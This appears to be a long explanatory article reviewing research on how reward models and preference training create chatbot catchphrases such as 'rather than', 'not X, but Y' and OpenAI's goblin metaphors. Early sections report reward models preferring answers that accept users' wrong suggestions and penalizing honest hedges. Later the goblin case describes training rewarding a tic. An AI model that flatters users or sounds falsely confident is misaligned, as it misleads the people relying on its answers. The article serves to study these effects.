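All five of their reward models penalized the hedge. When only the correct answer included it, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The researchers argue that a reward model should at least prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong answer. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the reward model usually chose the confident one. On math questions, the reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard chose the hedged version less than 1% of the time.

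This is strong evidence that a few words can change a reward model's choice, and it suggests why a chatbot might learn to sound confident. But a hedge carries information, so the result doesn't show that reward models respond as strongly to a phrase that adds nothing.

The same reward models also favored agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is...") to questions that a reward model could otherwise get right. The reward models then preferred the answer that accepted the suggestion in 24–63% of cases. The position of the correct option in a list also affected their accuracy.

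The researchers tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward model. For hedging, they ran many hedged and direct answers through the model and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents hedging. They deleted the part of each answer's activations that lies along this direction before the model scored the answer.

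This worked well for the hedge, whose average penalty fell from 22.6 percentage points to about zero while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. It worked badly for agreement. In one reward model, deleting the direction for agreement cut acceptance of correct suggestions from 96% to 28% on math questions the model had got wrong by itself. On questions it had got right, its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. Reward models seem to represent agreeing with a user who is right much as they represent agreeing with one who is wrong. A bias toward one fixed phrase may therefore be easier to remove than a bias toward the attitude behind it.

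### When reward models favor a familiar style

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. To measure how typical an answer is of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they divided the log-probability that Qwen assigns to the answer by the answer's length, then subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other models. The subtraction corrects for some answers being easy for every model to predict. If Qwen's figure is −0.50 and the median is −0.60, the difference is 0.10, so the answer is more typical of Qwen than of the others.

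They did this for ten Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 4,800 answers from 24 models, and correlated the results with the scores from each reward model. The correlations were weak on average, with a mean absolute value of 0.08–0.12, but ranged from −0.23 to 0.37 for individual models. Squaring the largest gives 0.14, so one model's style could account for up to 14% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

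Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to favor styles that are common in their training data, and warn that this could reward "familiar" phrasing. A reward model could learn to favor a phrase even if no rater cared about it. Suppose a preference dataset pairs answers from two models, A and B, and A wins 60% of the time because it is more accurate. A writes "it's worth noting" in 10% of its answers and B in 2%, regardless of accuracy. In about 84% of the pairs where only one answer contains the phrase, that answer is A's. The answer with the phrase therefore wins about 57% of the time in those pairs.

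A reward model that measured accuracy perfectly would give the phrase no credit. But accuracy is hard to measure, and A's style may be easy to recognize, so a real reward model might give the phrase some of the credit for A's accuracy. If it gave the phrase all the credit, the bonus would be 0.28, and training with β at 0.1 would multiply the phrase's odds by about 16. A chatbot could therefore learn another model's catchphrase from a reward model without imitating that model's answers.

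The evidence that this has happened is weaker than the example may suggest. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B. One of them dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it can't have learned that style from Qwen2.5's answers. It may have learned the style from similar writing by older models, or answers typical of Qwen2.5 may be better. The study didn't control for answer quality, and it pooled answers to different prompts, so some of the correlation could reflect which questions are easy for each model.

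The researchers also argue that a simple correction like the one for hedging can't work for style, but their own figures make this less certain. A basic classifier could detect style from the reward models' activations with a score of 0.66–0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they deleted a single direction, the score fell to 0.53–0.62. For length, which they count as correctable, the score after deletion was 0.51–0.77. But they don't report whether the deletion also removes the correlation between style and reward, which is what a developer would care about.

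### Scoring every one-word answer

A counterfactual test covers only the features that someone thought to include. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing features by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000.

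The reward models ranked words quite differently, even when they came from the same developer. One built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, while its counterpart built on Gemma ranked "love" near the top, with "sonder" close behind. The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. Few raters are likely to have expressed a preference for it, so a reward model can apparently score an obscure word highly because of what it has learned about related words.

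Association can raise the score of a phrase like "it's worth noting", and it can also lower a word's score. Some reward models gave very low scores to ordinary terms for gay and Black people. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples in preference data, and that the models therefore learned to penalize the words themselves.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The relationship was significant for eight of the ten reward models when the prompt asked for the "greatest" thing, for all ten with "best" and for seven with "worst". Since positive words are more common in English, the researchers then controlled for how positive each word is. The relationship remained significant for five models with "greatest", two with "best" and eight with "worst", so it is much less consistent than it first appears. Like the typicality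 bias in human ratings, a preference for common words might help explain why chatbots overuse "crucial", but it would make them less likely to use "delve".

Some of these biases may come from the base model that a developer trained into the reward model. Reward models with similar RewardBench rankings ranked the words similarly, and sharing a base model made their word rankings slightly more similar still. The regression coefficient was 0.05 for sharing a base model, compared with 0.69 for the RewardBench ranking. A reward model may therefore score a word highly even if its raters never favored it.

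It is unclear how much this applies to normal answers. People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and most catchphrases are several words long and fit only certain contexts.

### Finding features in the preference data

Another way to avoid choosing features in advance is to look for them in the preference data. This is difficult because, as in the tomato example, two answers usually differ in many ways at once. To narrow down the possible reasons for a choice, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used language models to propose reasons and condense them into a few named dimensions. Ten dimensions captured roughly 14–17% of the variation among moral dilemmas and among movies, but 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot answers.

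Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict raters' choices in seven preference datasets. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that described each difference with about four features out of a set of 32. A language model named each feature after comparing five pairs in which it was strong. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. Some of the results concern tone and style:

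| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (values and controversial topics) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The figures for uncertainty and definitive answers are consistent with the penalty that reward models gave to "I'm not entirely sure", and suggest that such a penalty can come from the raters. Other preferences conflict between datasets. Chatbot Arena users strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other general feature the researchers compared. Whether a reward model favors an informal catchphrase may therefore depend on which datasets the developer combined.

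These features predict choices but may not cause them. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature in either case, so it can reward a phrase that merely accompanies good answers.

The researchers also showed that changing a small number of labels can change a reward model's behavior. Chatbot Arena users often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on their votes picked the right answer 8.9% of the time on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which this contrast was strongest, a retrained reward model scored 46.2% and did no worse on other tests. In principle, a developer could reverse the votes on pairs that contain a catchphrase, retrain the reward model, and measure how much its score for the phrase changes.

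Finding the catchphrase this way would be harder because the method uses only 32 features per dataset, so it picks up broad differences. The features that Movva and colleagues highlight appear in 4–45% of cases, so a phrase found in 1% of answers would probably not have its own feature. Together, the features recover about two-thirds of a reward model's ability to predict choices, so they could miss substantial effects.

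Preference data can also fail to measure a preference, because raters can express one only about things that differ between the two answers. If a chatbot uses a phrase in half of its answers, about half of the pairs sampled from it will have the phrase in only one answer. If it comes to use the phrase in 95% of its answers, just under 10% of pairs will. Comparisons between the chatbot's own answers then contain less information about whether people like the phrase. Collecting answers from many models, as PRISM did with 21, restores the variation. But it also brings back the problem of model A and model B, because the phrase then helps to identify which model wrote the answer.

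### From a score to a habit

Even a well-measured bias in a reward model may never become a habit of the chatbot trained with it. Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether the biases they found carry over to trained chatbots, and they note that this may depend on the starting model, the training algorithm and the method of sampling answers.

For example, suppose the reference model uses the word "sonder" in one of every 100,000 answers and the reward model favors it enough to multiply its odds by 55. The trained chatbot would still use it in only about one of every 1,800 answers, and few users would notice. In practice, the word might be even rarer, because the chatbot would almost never write it during training, leaving the algorithm almost nothing to reinforce. A weaker preference for a phrase that the chatbot already uses in 5% of its answers would have a far more visible effect.

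The reverse error is also possible, because a phrase that raises scores from a company's private reward model may have no effect on scores from an open one. A null result therefore doesn't rule out a bias in a commercial chatbot's training. Open reward models differ widely in how they score single words, so this is a serious possibility. Normally, only the developer can run the best test, which would be to take the chatbot's own answers from early in training, remove the phrase from some and add it to others, and score them all with the reward model used in training.

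## Following "not X, but Y" from preference data to finished model

Three studies from 2026 trace constructions that reject one idea and put another in its place, including "not X, but Y" (in Mandarin, *bushi X, ershi Y*) and "rather than". Researchers have looked for these forms in finished text, preference data, reward model scores and checkpoints, so there is more evidence about them than about "delve", but the results are mixed.

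### Counts by genre and attempts at a remedy

*Artificial Epanorthosis* takes its title from the classical term for correcting one's own words. The researcher had three sizes of Claude write short texts in eight genres, seven of which had human texts for comparison. The counts cover "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence version, "Not X. Y".

| Genre | Human texts, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Overuse ratio |
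| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Only the results for speeches (p = 0.03) and informal answers (p = 0.05) reach the usual standard of significance, and neither is significant after correcting for seven tests. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their eras, so the speech comparison is partly between centuries.

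The automatic search for the pattern also makes many mistakes. In a check on Italian text, 82% of its matches in model writing were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human writing. If the English version has the same error rates, the ratio rises from about 2 to about 11 for speeches and from 0.2 to about 0.8 for informal answers. These corrected figures are very rough because the Italian check included only 26 passages of model text.

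If Claude does use the pattern less than people do in informal answers, that is hard to reconcile with the reward model explanation. A fixed bonus for the pattern would multiply its odds by the same factor in every genre, including informal answers, the genre closest to ordinary chatbot use. Claude could still end up below the human rate if the reference model used the pattern even less, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this. *Artificial Epanorthosis* calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of the overuse, but it infers this from the general appeal of confident phrasing and from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. The three Claude models also share one training pipeline, so they can't show whether the same cause applies to other chatbots.

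The researcher then tried several ways to reduce the pattern in Italian, where people use it about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words in essays and speeches.

| Remedy | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished draft | 59.9 | 0 |
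| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The last two remedies trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. With DPO, the adapter learned to rank the plain answer above the emphatic one in nearly all the training pairs, yet the model used the pattern slightly more in its own writing. A model can therefore learn a preference from the data without following it when it writes. SFT on the plain answers nearly eliminated the pattern, but that run also had more data and a larger adapter, so the two results are not directly comparable.

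Running the SFT adapter at 75% strength brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, almost exactly the human rate. At 25% strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0. These results don't show where the habit came from, because training a model to imitate plain answers can overwrite a habit whatever its cause.

### When is a correction needed?

A construction can be frequent without being inappropriate. "Not X, but Y" is an ordinary way to correct a misunderstanding, and a chatbot whose users are often mistaken would have good reason to use it. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, separate the two questions for the Mandarin form. They put each use through a decision tree with six questions:

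1. Is the correction false or self-contradictory?
2. Does it attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it?
3. Does it reject X inappropriately or make the passage hard to follow?
4. Do X and Y form a recognizable contrast, with Y replacing X?
5. Does something in the context give a reason to rule out X?
6. Does ruling out X help to settle a question that is still open?

A use is defective if the answer to any of the first three questions is "yes." Otherwise, it is optional (correct but unneeded) if the answer to any of the last three is "no." Any other use is substantive.

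One of the paper's examples is "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". If this is true, the sentence passes all six questions when the user has written that a faster processor didn't help. It fails question 5 when nobody has mentioned the processor, and question 6 when the answer already ruled out the processor two paragraphs earlier.

Peng and colleagues collected 5,285 answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts from commercial models by OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The models used the form from 2.5 times (GLM) to 9.2 times (DeepSeek) as densely as people did. The human texts, which include exam answers, student essays and online medical advice, were written for different prompts. They contain only 38 uses, so sampling error alone could make the measured human rate about a third too high or too low.

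The researchers applied the tree to 307 of the models' uses:

| Type of use | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Almost all the optional uses failed question 5 or 6. Those that repeated a settled point typically came about 86% of the way through an answer, and a third of them followed a summary cue such as "in short".

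The difference between models and people is less certain than it looks in the table. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the models' uses and people reviewed its labels, but OpenAI's Codex labeled the human uses and nobody reviewed those labels. On a sample of 100 uses, two people trained in linguistics agreed on the main category 77 times. If they had chosen at random between two equally common categories, they would have agreed about 50 times. The 307 uses were also selected, so they may not represent everything the models wrote.

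If these shares hold for all five models, deleting every optional and defective use would still leave the models at about 1.2 to 4.2 times people's total rate. Some of that excess may reflect the prompts, which could have contained more misunderstandings than the human texts responded to.

A small reward bonus for the form, whether or not it is needed, could produce both the overuse and the larger share of unneeded uses. Suppose a text has 100 places where the form could go. In two of them, the context calls for a correction, and people use the form half the time. In the other 98, it doesn't, and people use the form 0.5% of the time. That gives about 1.5 uses, a third of them unneeded. If training multiplies the odds by five everywhere, as a 52% preference does when β is 0.05, the form appears in about 1.7 of the two places that call for it and 2.4 of the other 98. The total is now 2.7 times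 the human figure, and 59% of the uses are unneeded. Needed uses can't grow much because there are few places for them. Example answers that raised the odds everywhere would have the same effect, so the pattern is consistent with a reward model bias but doesn't rule out that other cause.

### Reward models and judges on needed and unneeded corrections

To test the score itself, Peng and colleagues edited the chatbots' answers in two ways. They either reversed the order, giving "Y, not X", or deleted the rejected idea and kept only Y.

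Three of five open reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) preferred the original order in 68.3–76.8% of the unneeded uses, excluding ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original order, and InternLM2 preferred the reversed order. When another language model had given both versions identical scores on every applicable measure of general quality, the first three models still preferred the original order in 73.1–78.3% of pairs, again excluding ties. Excluding ties makes these preferences look stronger. Skywork tied on 26 of its 67 matched pairs, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its figure from 73% to 64%.

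Reversing the order barely changes the length or content, which makes this a cleaner minimal pair than most. But both versions reject X, so the test can't explain why a chatbot brings up X at all. It can only help explain why the chatbot writes "not X, but Y" instead of "Y, not X". The original sentence may also read more smoothly simply because nobody edited it.

Deleting the "not X" part tests the contrast more directly. In the quality-matched pairs, all five reward models scored the original higher more often than the edited version, in 53–69% of pairs excluding ties. The original is longer and has more content, which may explain part of the preference.

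The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol to judge the pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 is a slight preference for the original. Claude's average score for keeping the correction over deleting it was 0.630 when nothing in the context gave a reason to reject X, and 0.632 when the correction was needed. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 for the corrections without a reason. Neither model's scores differed measurably between the two cases. The reward models favored keeping X slightly more when the correction was needed, but the difference was only about 0.015 standard deviations of the reward.

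According to one answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the title came "not because he finally won" but because more than twenty years of effort had earned a complete redemption. Nobody had suggested the first explanation, and it is circular, since winning the final is how a team gets the title. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it to the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

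Claude Sonnet 5.5 also labeled these corrections as unneeded, so it can apparently identify one when asked. But it gives unneeded corrections little or no weight when it compares whole answers, even though the judging instructions mention concision. A developer who used it to label preference data would probably reward the construction whether or not the context called for it.

### The Mandarin form in preference data and checkpoints

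Peng and colleagues next looked for the form in the public preference data behind two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In both datasets, it appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones:

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen answers with the form | Rejected answers with the form | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 | +14.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 | +26.5% |

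These percentages rest on very few answers, presumably because little of the data is in Chinese. Tülu 3's split of 86 to 75 could easily be chance. The split in OLMo 2's data is less likely to be chance, but both differences disappear once the researchers adjust for the answers' length and share of Chinese characters. After that adjustment, the form multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by 0.95 in Tülu 3's data (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and by 1.04 in OLMo 2's (0.84 to 1.29). The datasets also aren't independent, since nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts appear in OLMo 2's.

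Both intervals include 1.08, which corresponds to a 52% preference. So these data provide no real evidence that raters favored the form, but they can't rule out a preference large enough to matter in training.

The researchers also ran the same 1,061 prompts through 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. In all five families, the form was more frequent after SFT than in the base model. It rose again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the only two families with a DPO checkpoint. For Tülu 3, SFT added about 0.02 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.15.

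An increase of 0.15 is one more use in every 65,000 characters. Some of the other changes depend on how the researchers treated faulty output. Excluding answers that broke off partway turned OLMo 2's rise from base model to SFT into a fall. In another family, MiMo, much of the density came from answers that repeated themselves. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the form less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. The direction of change in DPO fits the reward explanation, but most of these open models don't show the overuse it is meant to explain.

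### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than" in English papers on language technology, 4,744 from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers using it at least once rose from 36% to 94%. "Instead of" became less common, but its decline could account for only about 7% of the increase in "rather than". "X, not Y" rose even more steeply than "rather than" once the researchers allowed for false matches.

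The two researchers who found about one in ten uses from 2026 annoying were rarely annoyed by those from 2019. One marked four of roughly 250, and the other marked none. Of the 1,000 uses they labeled, one found 91 annoying and the other 66. They agreed on only 19 of these, though chance would have produced about six. Another researcher, whose labels the study didn't use, labeled a small sample and was annoyed by 12 of 16 uses from 2019 and 17 of 26 random uses from 2026. Some readers may dislike the phrase itself, whoever wrote it.

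The uses of "not X, but Y" that annoyed the two main readers tended to praise the preferred alternative and disparage the rejected one. Uses that decline to make a stronger claim, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", were also more annoying. The researchers call these disavowals. In a separate set that included papers by GPT models, one reader found 52% of disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of other uses. The other reader's figures were 21% and 5%. In that set, 28% of GPT-5.6-sol's uses were disavowals, compared with none of those from GPT-4o or 2019 papers.

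A disavowal can annoy readers even when the model had a reason to write it, so annoyance doesn't measure need. When Claude models revised their papers after a critical review, disavowals rose from 10.6% to 22.7% of uses. If the reviewer had complained of exaggerated claims, the model had a reason to disown them. But readers of the finished paper never see the review, so to them the disavowal seems to deny something nobody had claimed.

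### What raters reward, and what an instruction can do

Zamaraeva and colleagues then checked whether five contrastive forms predicted raters' choices in four preference datasets, allowing for answer length. The figures are odds ratios, so 1.37 means that an answer with the form had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen as one without it.

| Form | HelpSteer2 (human raters) | HelpSteer3 (human raters) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 as rater) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o as rater) |
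| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not only … but" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

People favored "rather than" more than the language models did. The human odds ratios imply that, given two otherwise equal answers, people would choose the one with the phrase about 58% and 55% of the time. Under the formulas for optimal training, a preference that strong would be far more than enough to create a habit. But answers with "rather than" may also be more careful or better informed, and the comparison adjusts only for length.

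UltraFeedback also provides a randomized experiment. Its developers generated 256,000 answers with randomly assigned instructions, some asking for honesty and others for helpfulness. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction multiplied the odds of "rather than" by 1.15, of "not X but Y" by 1.34, and of "not only … but" by 0.68. An instruction to state an explicit confidence level made "rather than" less common (odds ratio 0.85).

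Because the assignment was random, the instruction must have caused these differences. A general request for honesty seems to encourage a model to display caution by rejecting stronger claims. However, the instruction raised the odds by 15%, which is tiny beside GPT-6-sol's overuse ratio of 18, and the models in this experiment date from 2023. The result makes it plausible that training for honesty encourages the phrase, but the experiment tested an instruction in a prompt, not a training objective.

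### How much of the reward is for the contrast?

For each sentence pair, Zamaraeva and colleagues also gave four open reward models a third version with the "rather than" clause deleted. Comparing all three versions separates the reward for extra text from the reward for the clause itself. The table shows the average gains in reward over the third version.

| Reward model | Gain from the "rather than" clause | Gain from another clause of the same length | Difference |
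| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The replacement clause, which contained no contrast, produced 54% to 70% of the gain. So most of the apparent reward for "rather than" is a reward for more text, as expected from reward models' known length bias.

The remainder is still large. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would choose the sentence with "rather than" 56% of the time for a gap of 0.26 and 76% of the time for a gap of 1.13. The reward models scored each sentence as if it were a complete answer, so a single clause would probably matter less in an answer of several paragraphs.

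Claude Opus 5.5 wrote only one replacement for each clause, and the original may have fitted the sentence better. In sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four reward models scored the original clearly higher than the replacement. All four reward models come from the same Skywork family, so their scores are far from independent.

The reward models gave the clause more reward in uses that had annoyed one of the two readers than in uses that reader found legitimate, and the difference was clear for three of the four models. This is some of the best evidence that reward models can favor the clause where it makes the text worse. They gave no clear extra reward to the uses that annoyed the other reader.

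### The same model, two constructions

Both teams tested checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. Its preference data is public, so outsiders can compare the preference in the data with what the model learned, which they can't do for a commercial chatbot.

The data slightly favor "rather than". An odds ratio of 1.09 is equivalent to a 52% preference, and with β at 0.1, the formula for the optimal chatbot predicts that the phrase's odds would rise by a factor of about 2.4. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no such rise when they had the checkpoints write papers from real titles and abstracts:

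| Writer | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 abstracts | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original authors | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3, finished | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

Across all their first drafts, the SFT checkpoint used "rather than" 23 times and the DPO checkpoint 21 times. These counts are too small to show whether the phrase became slightly more or less common. But if its odds had more than doubled, the difference would probably have been visible, especially since the DPO checkpoint wrote somewhat longer papers.

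The Mandarin form showed the opposite pattern. After controlling for length and language, the researchers found no preference for it in the data, yet it became more common during DPO. The English "not X but Y" had an odds ratio of 0.81 in the same data, so if Tülu 3 had carried the English preference over to Chinese, the Mandarin form should have become rarer.

These results don't refute the formula, because DPO on a fixed set of pairs may stop well short of the optimum the formula describes. What the model learned from general assistant tasks may also not carry over to writing research papers, and the increase in the Mandarin form is small enough to be due to chance. Still, in Tülu 3, a measured preference for a phrase didn't predict whether the phrase became more common. That is a good reason not to infer the size of a preference from a phrase's frequency.

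### What remains of the reward explanation for commercial models

The open models show that preference optimization on data that slightly favors a phrase needn't turn it into a catchphrase. OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. When writing from the 2019 abstracts, GPT-4o, which has also gone through preference optimization, used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the original authors, while GPT-5.6-sol used it 1.62 times. The difference must come from some change between those models, which could be in the preference data, the example answers, the reasoning training or several of these.

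Commercial developers' data may contain stronger preferences than Tülu 3's. Human raters favored "rather than" by a wider margin than GPT-4o did, so a developer who relied more on people could end up with a reward model that scores the phrase higher. Commercial chatbots also usually go through more reinforcement learning on newly written answers, and that kind of training increased formatting habits more than DPO on fixed pairs did. The reward explanation therefore remains plausible for these models, and scores from open reward models make it more plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

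A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards spreads these phrases. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests argues that when a model works its way to a correct answer in writing, training reinforces the language it used along the way. Solving a problem often means rejecting one possibility in favor of another, so this training could make corrective phrases more common even if no rater prefers them. Tülu 3's last training stage used this method, and "rather than" did not become more common during it. One small model is weak evidence against either this explanation or the reward-model one.

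Commercial models may also replace one form with another. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers based on the 2019 abstracts, its rate of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. If the underlying preference is for sounding careful, a count of any single phrase will miss part of it, and a developer who penalizes that phrase may only cause the model to use a different one. Druck's broader category of corrective phrases is less affected by this problem.

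Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the next test needs a model with a habit of writing "not X, but Y" and a known training history. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that would not require finding such a model. A researcher would start several runs from the same SFT model, use the same prompts and amount of training, and change only the preference pairs that contain the construction. The researcher would repeat the runs with different random seeds to see whether those pairs make the construction more common, then apply the decision tree to see whether the additional uses were needed.

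## OpenAI's investigation of the goblins

When ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, OpenAI could look at the answers its model had written during training and the rewards they had received. Outside researchers who studied "rather than" had to rely on open reward models and the checkpoints of a small open chatbot. OpenAI's account of April 29, 2026 is therefore unusually direct evidence about a commercial chatbot's catchphrase, although it leaves out most of the numbers an outsider would need to check it.

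### From a verbal tic to one personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. OpenAI found that since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's output and "gremlin" 52% more common. These figures compare ChatGPT with its own earlier output, not with people. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

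The overuse of creature words is well established. It became hard to miss with GPT-5.4, and users were already discussing it in a Hacker News thread titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* The comparison site LM Arena later confirmed the trend by plotting creature words in its own traffic, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's account.

A second analysis at OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in one optional setting. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Their rate was therefore about 78 times that of all other responses:

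(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the figure of 78 isn't evidence of a reward either. Prompting a model for playful language will produce more whimsical metaphors even without a reward for them, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. A single conversation can also contain many mentions. One commenter on the *Goblin Mode* post told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, and goblins then appeared in every other turn.

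### What the audit compared

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for favoring the creature words.

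Suppose the model answers the tomato question eight times, and two answers mention "root-rot goblins". If those two average 0.70 on the Nerdy reward and the other six average 0.62, the uplift for this task is 0.08. Averaging the uplift over many tasks would give the uplift for a dataset. OpenAI reports that the uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favored creature words, not how strongly. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16 of them. If the reward had no bias for or against creature words and the datasets were independent, a share at least this high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out. If it had checked ten unbiased rewards, the chance that at least one would show a share this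 high is about 12%. If the audit covered hundreds of datasets, chance would not plausibly explain the result.

The audit compared answers to the same task, which controls for the topic. A question about a fantasy game is more likely to get an answer that mentions goblins and may also be easy to answer playfully, so a comparison across different tasks would have been misleading. It also used the actual reward and the model's own answers.

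OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without goblins doesn't control for the rest of the answer. An answer with a goblin in it probably contains other jokes and metaphors too, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favor those. If the model was given the same task several times during training, its later answers could also have contained more goblins and, for unrelated reasons, scored higher. OpenAI reports no minimal pairs, such as the same answer with "root-rot goblins" changed to "root rot".

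This gap matters less for explaining why the word spread than for determining what was rewarded. Shapira and colleagues' proof implies that if playful answers score higher and tend to contain goblins, training can produce more goblins even when the word itself isn't rewarded. OpenAI's search of later training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reward for whimsical comparisons explains this range of creatures more easily than a bonus for one word. OpenAI similarly wrote that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

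*The goblins are the paperclips* compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues a narrow goal with disastrous results. It also says the model "converged" on creature metaphors as a shortcut, which is a stronger conclusion than the audit supports. A model that had converged on goblins would use them in nearly every Nerdy answer, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of those answers contained one.

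### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model answered under the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't directly explain goblins in other conversations. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

Suppose "goblin" appears in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, and training makes it five times as common in both. It would then appear in 5% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of the others. This is roughly what would happen if the model had learned to favor the word everywhere, rather than only when the prompt called for a nerdy mentor.

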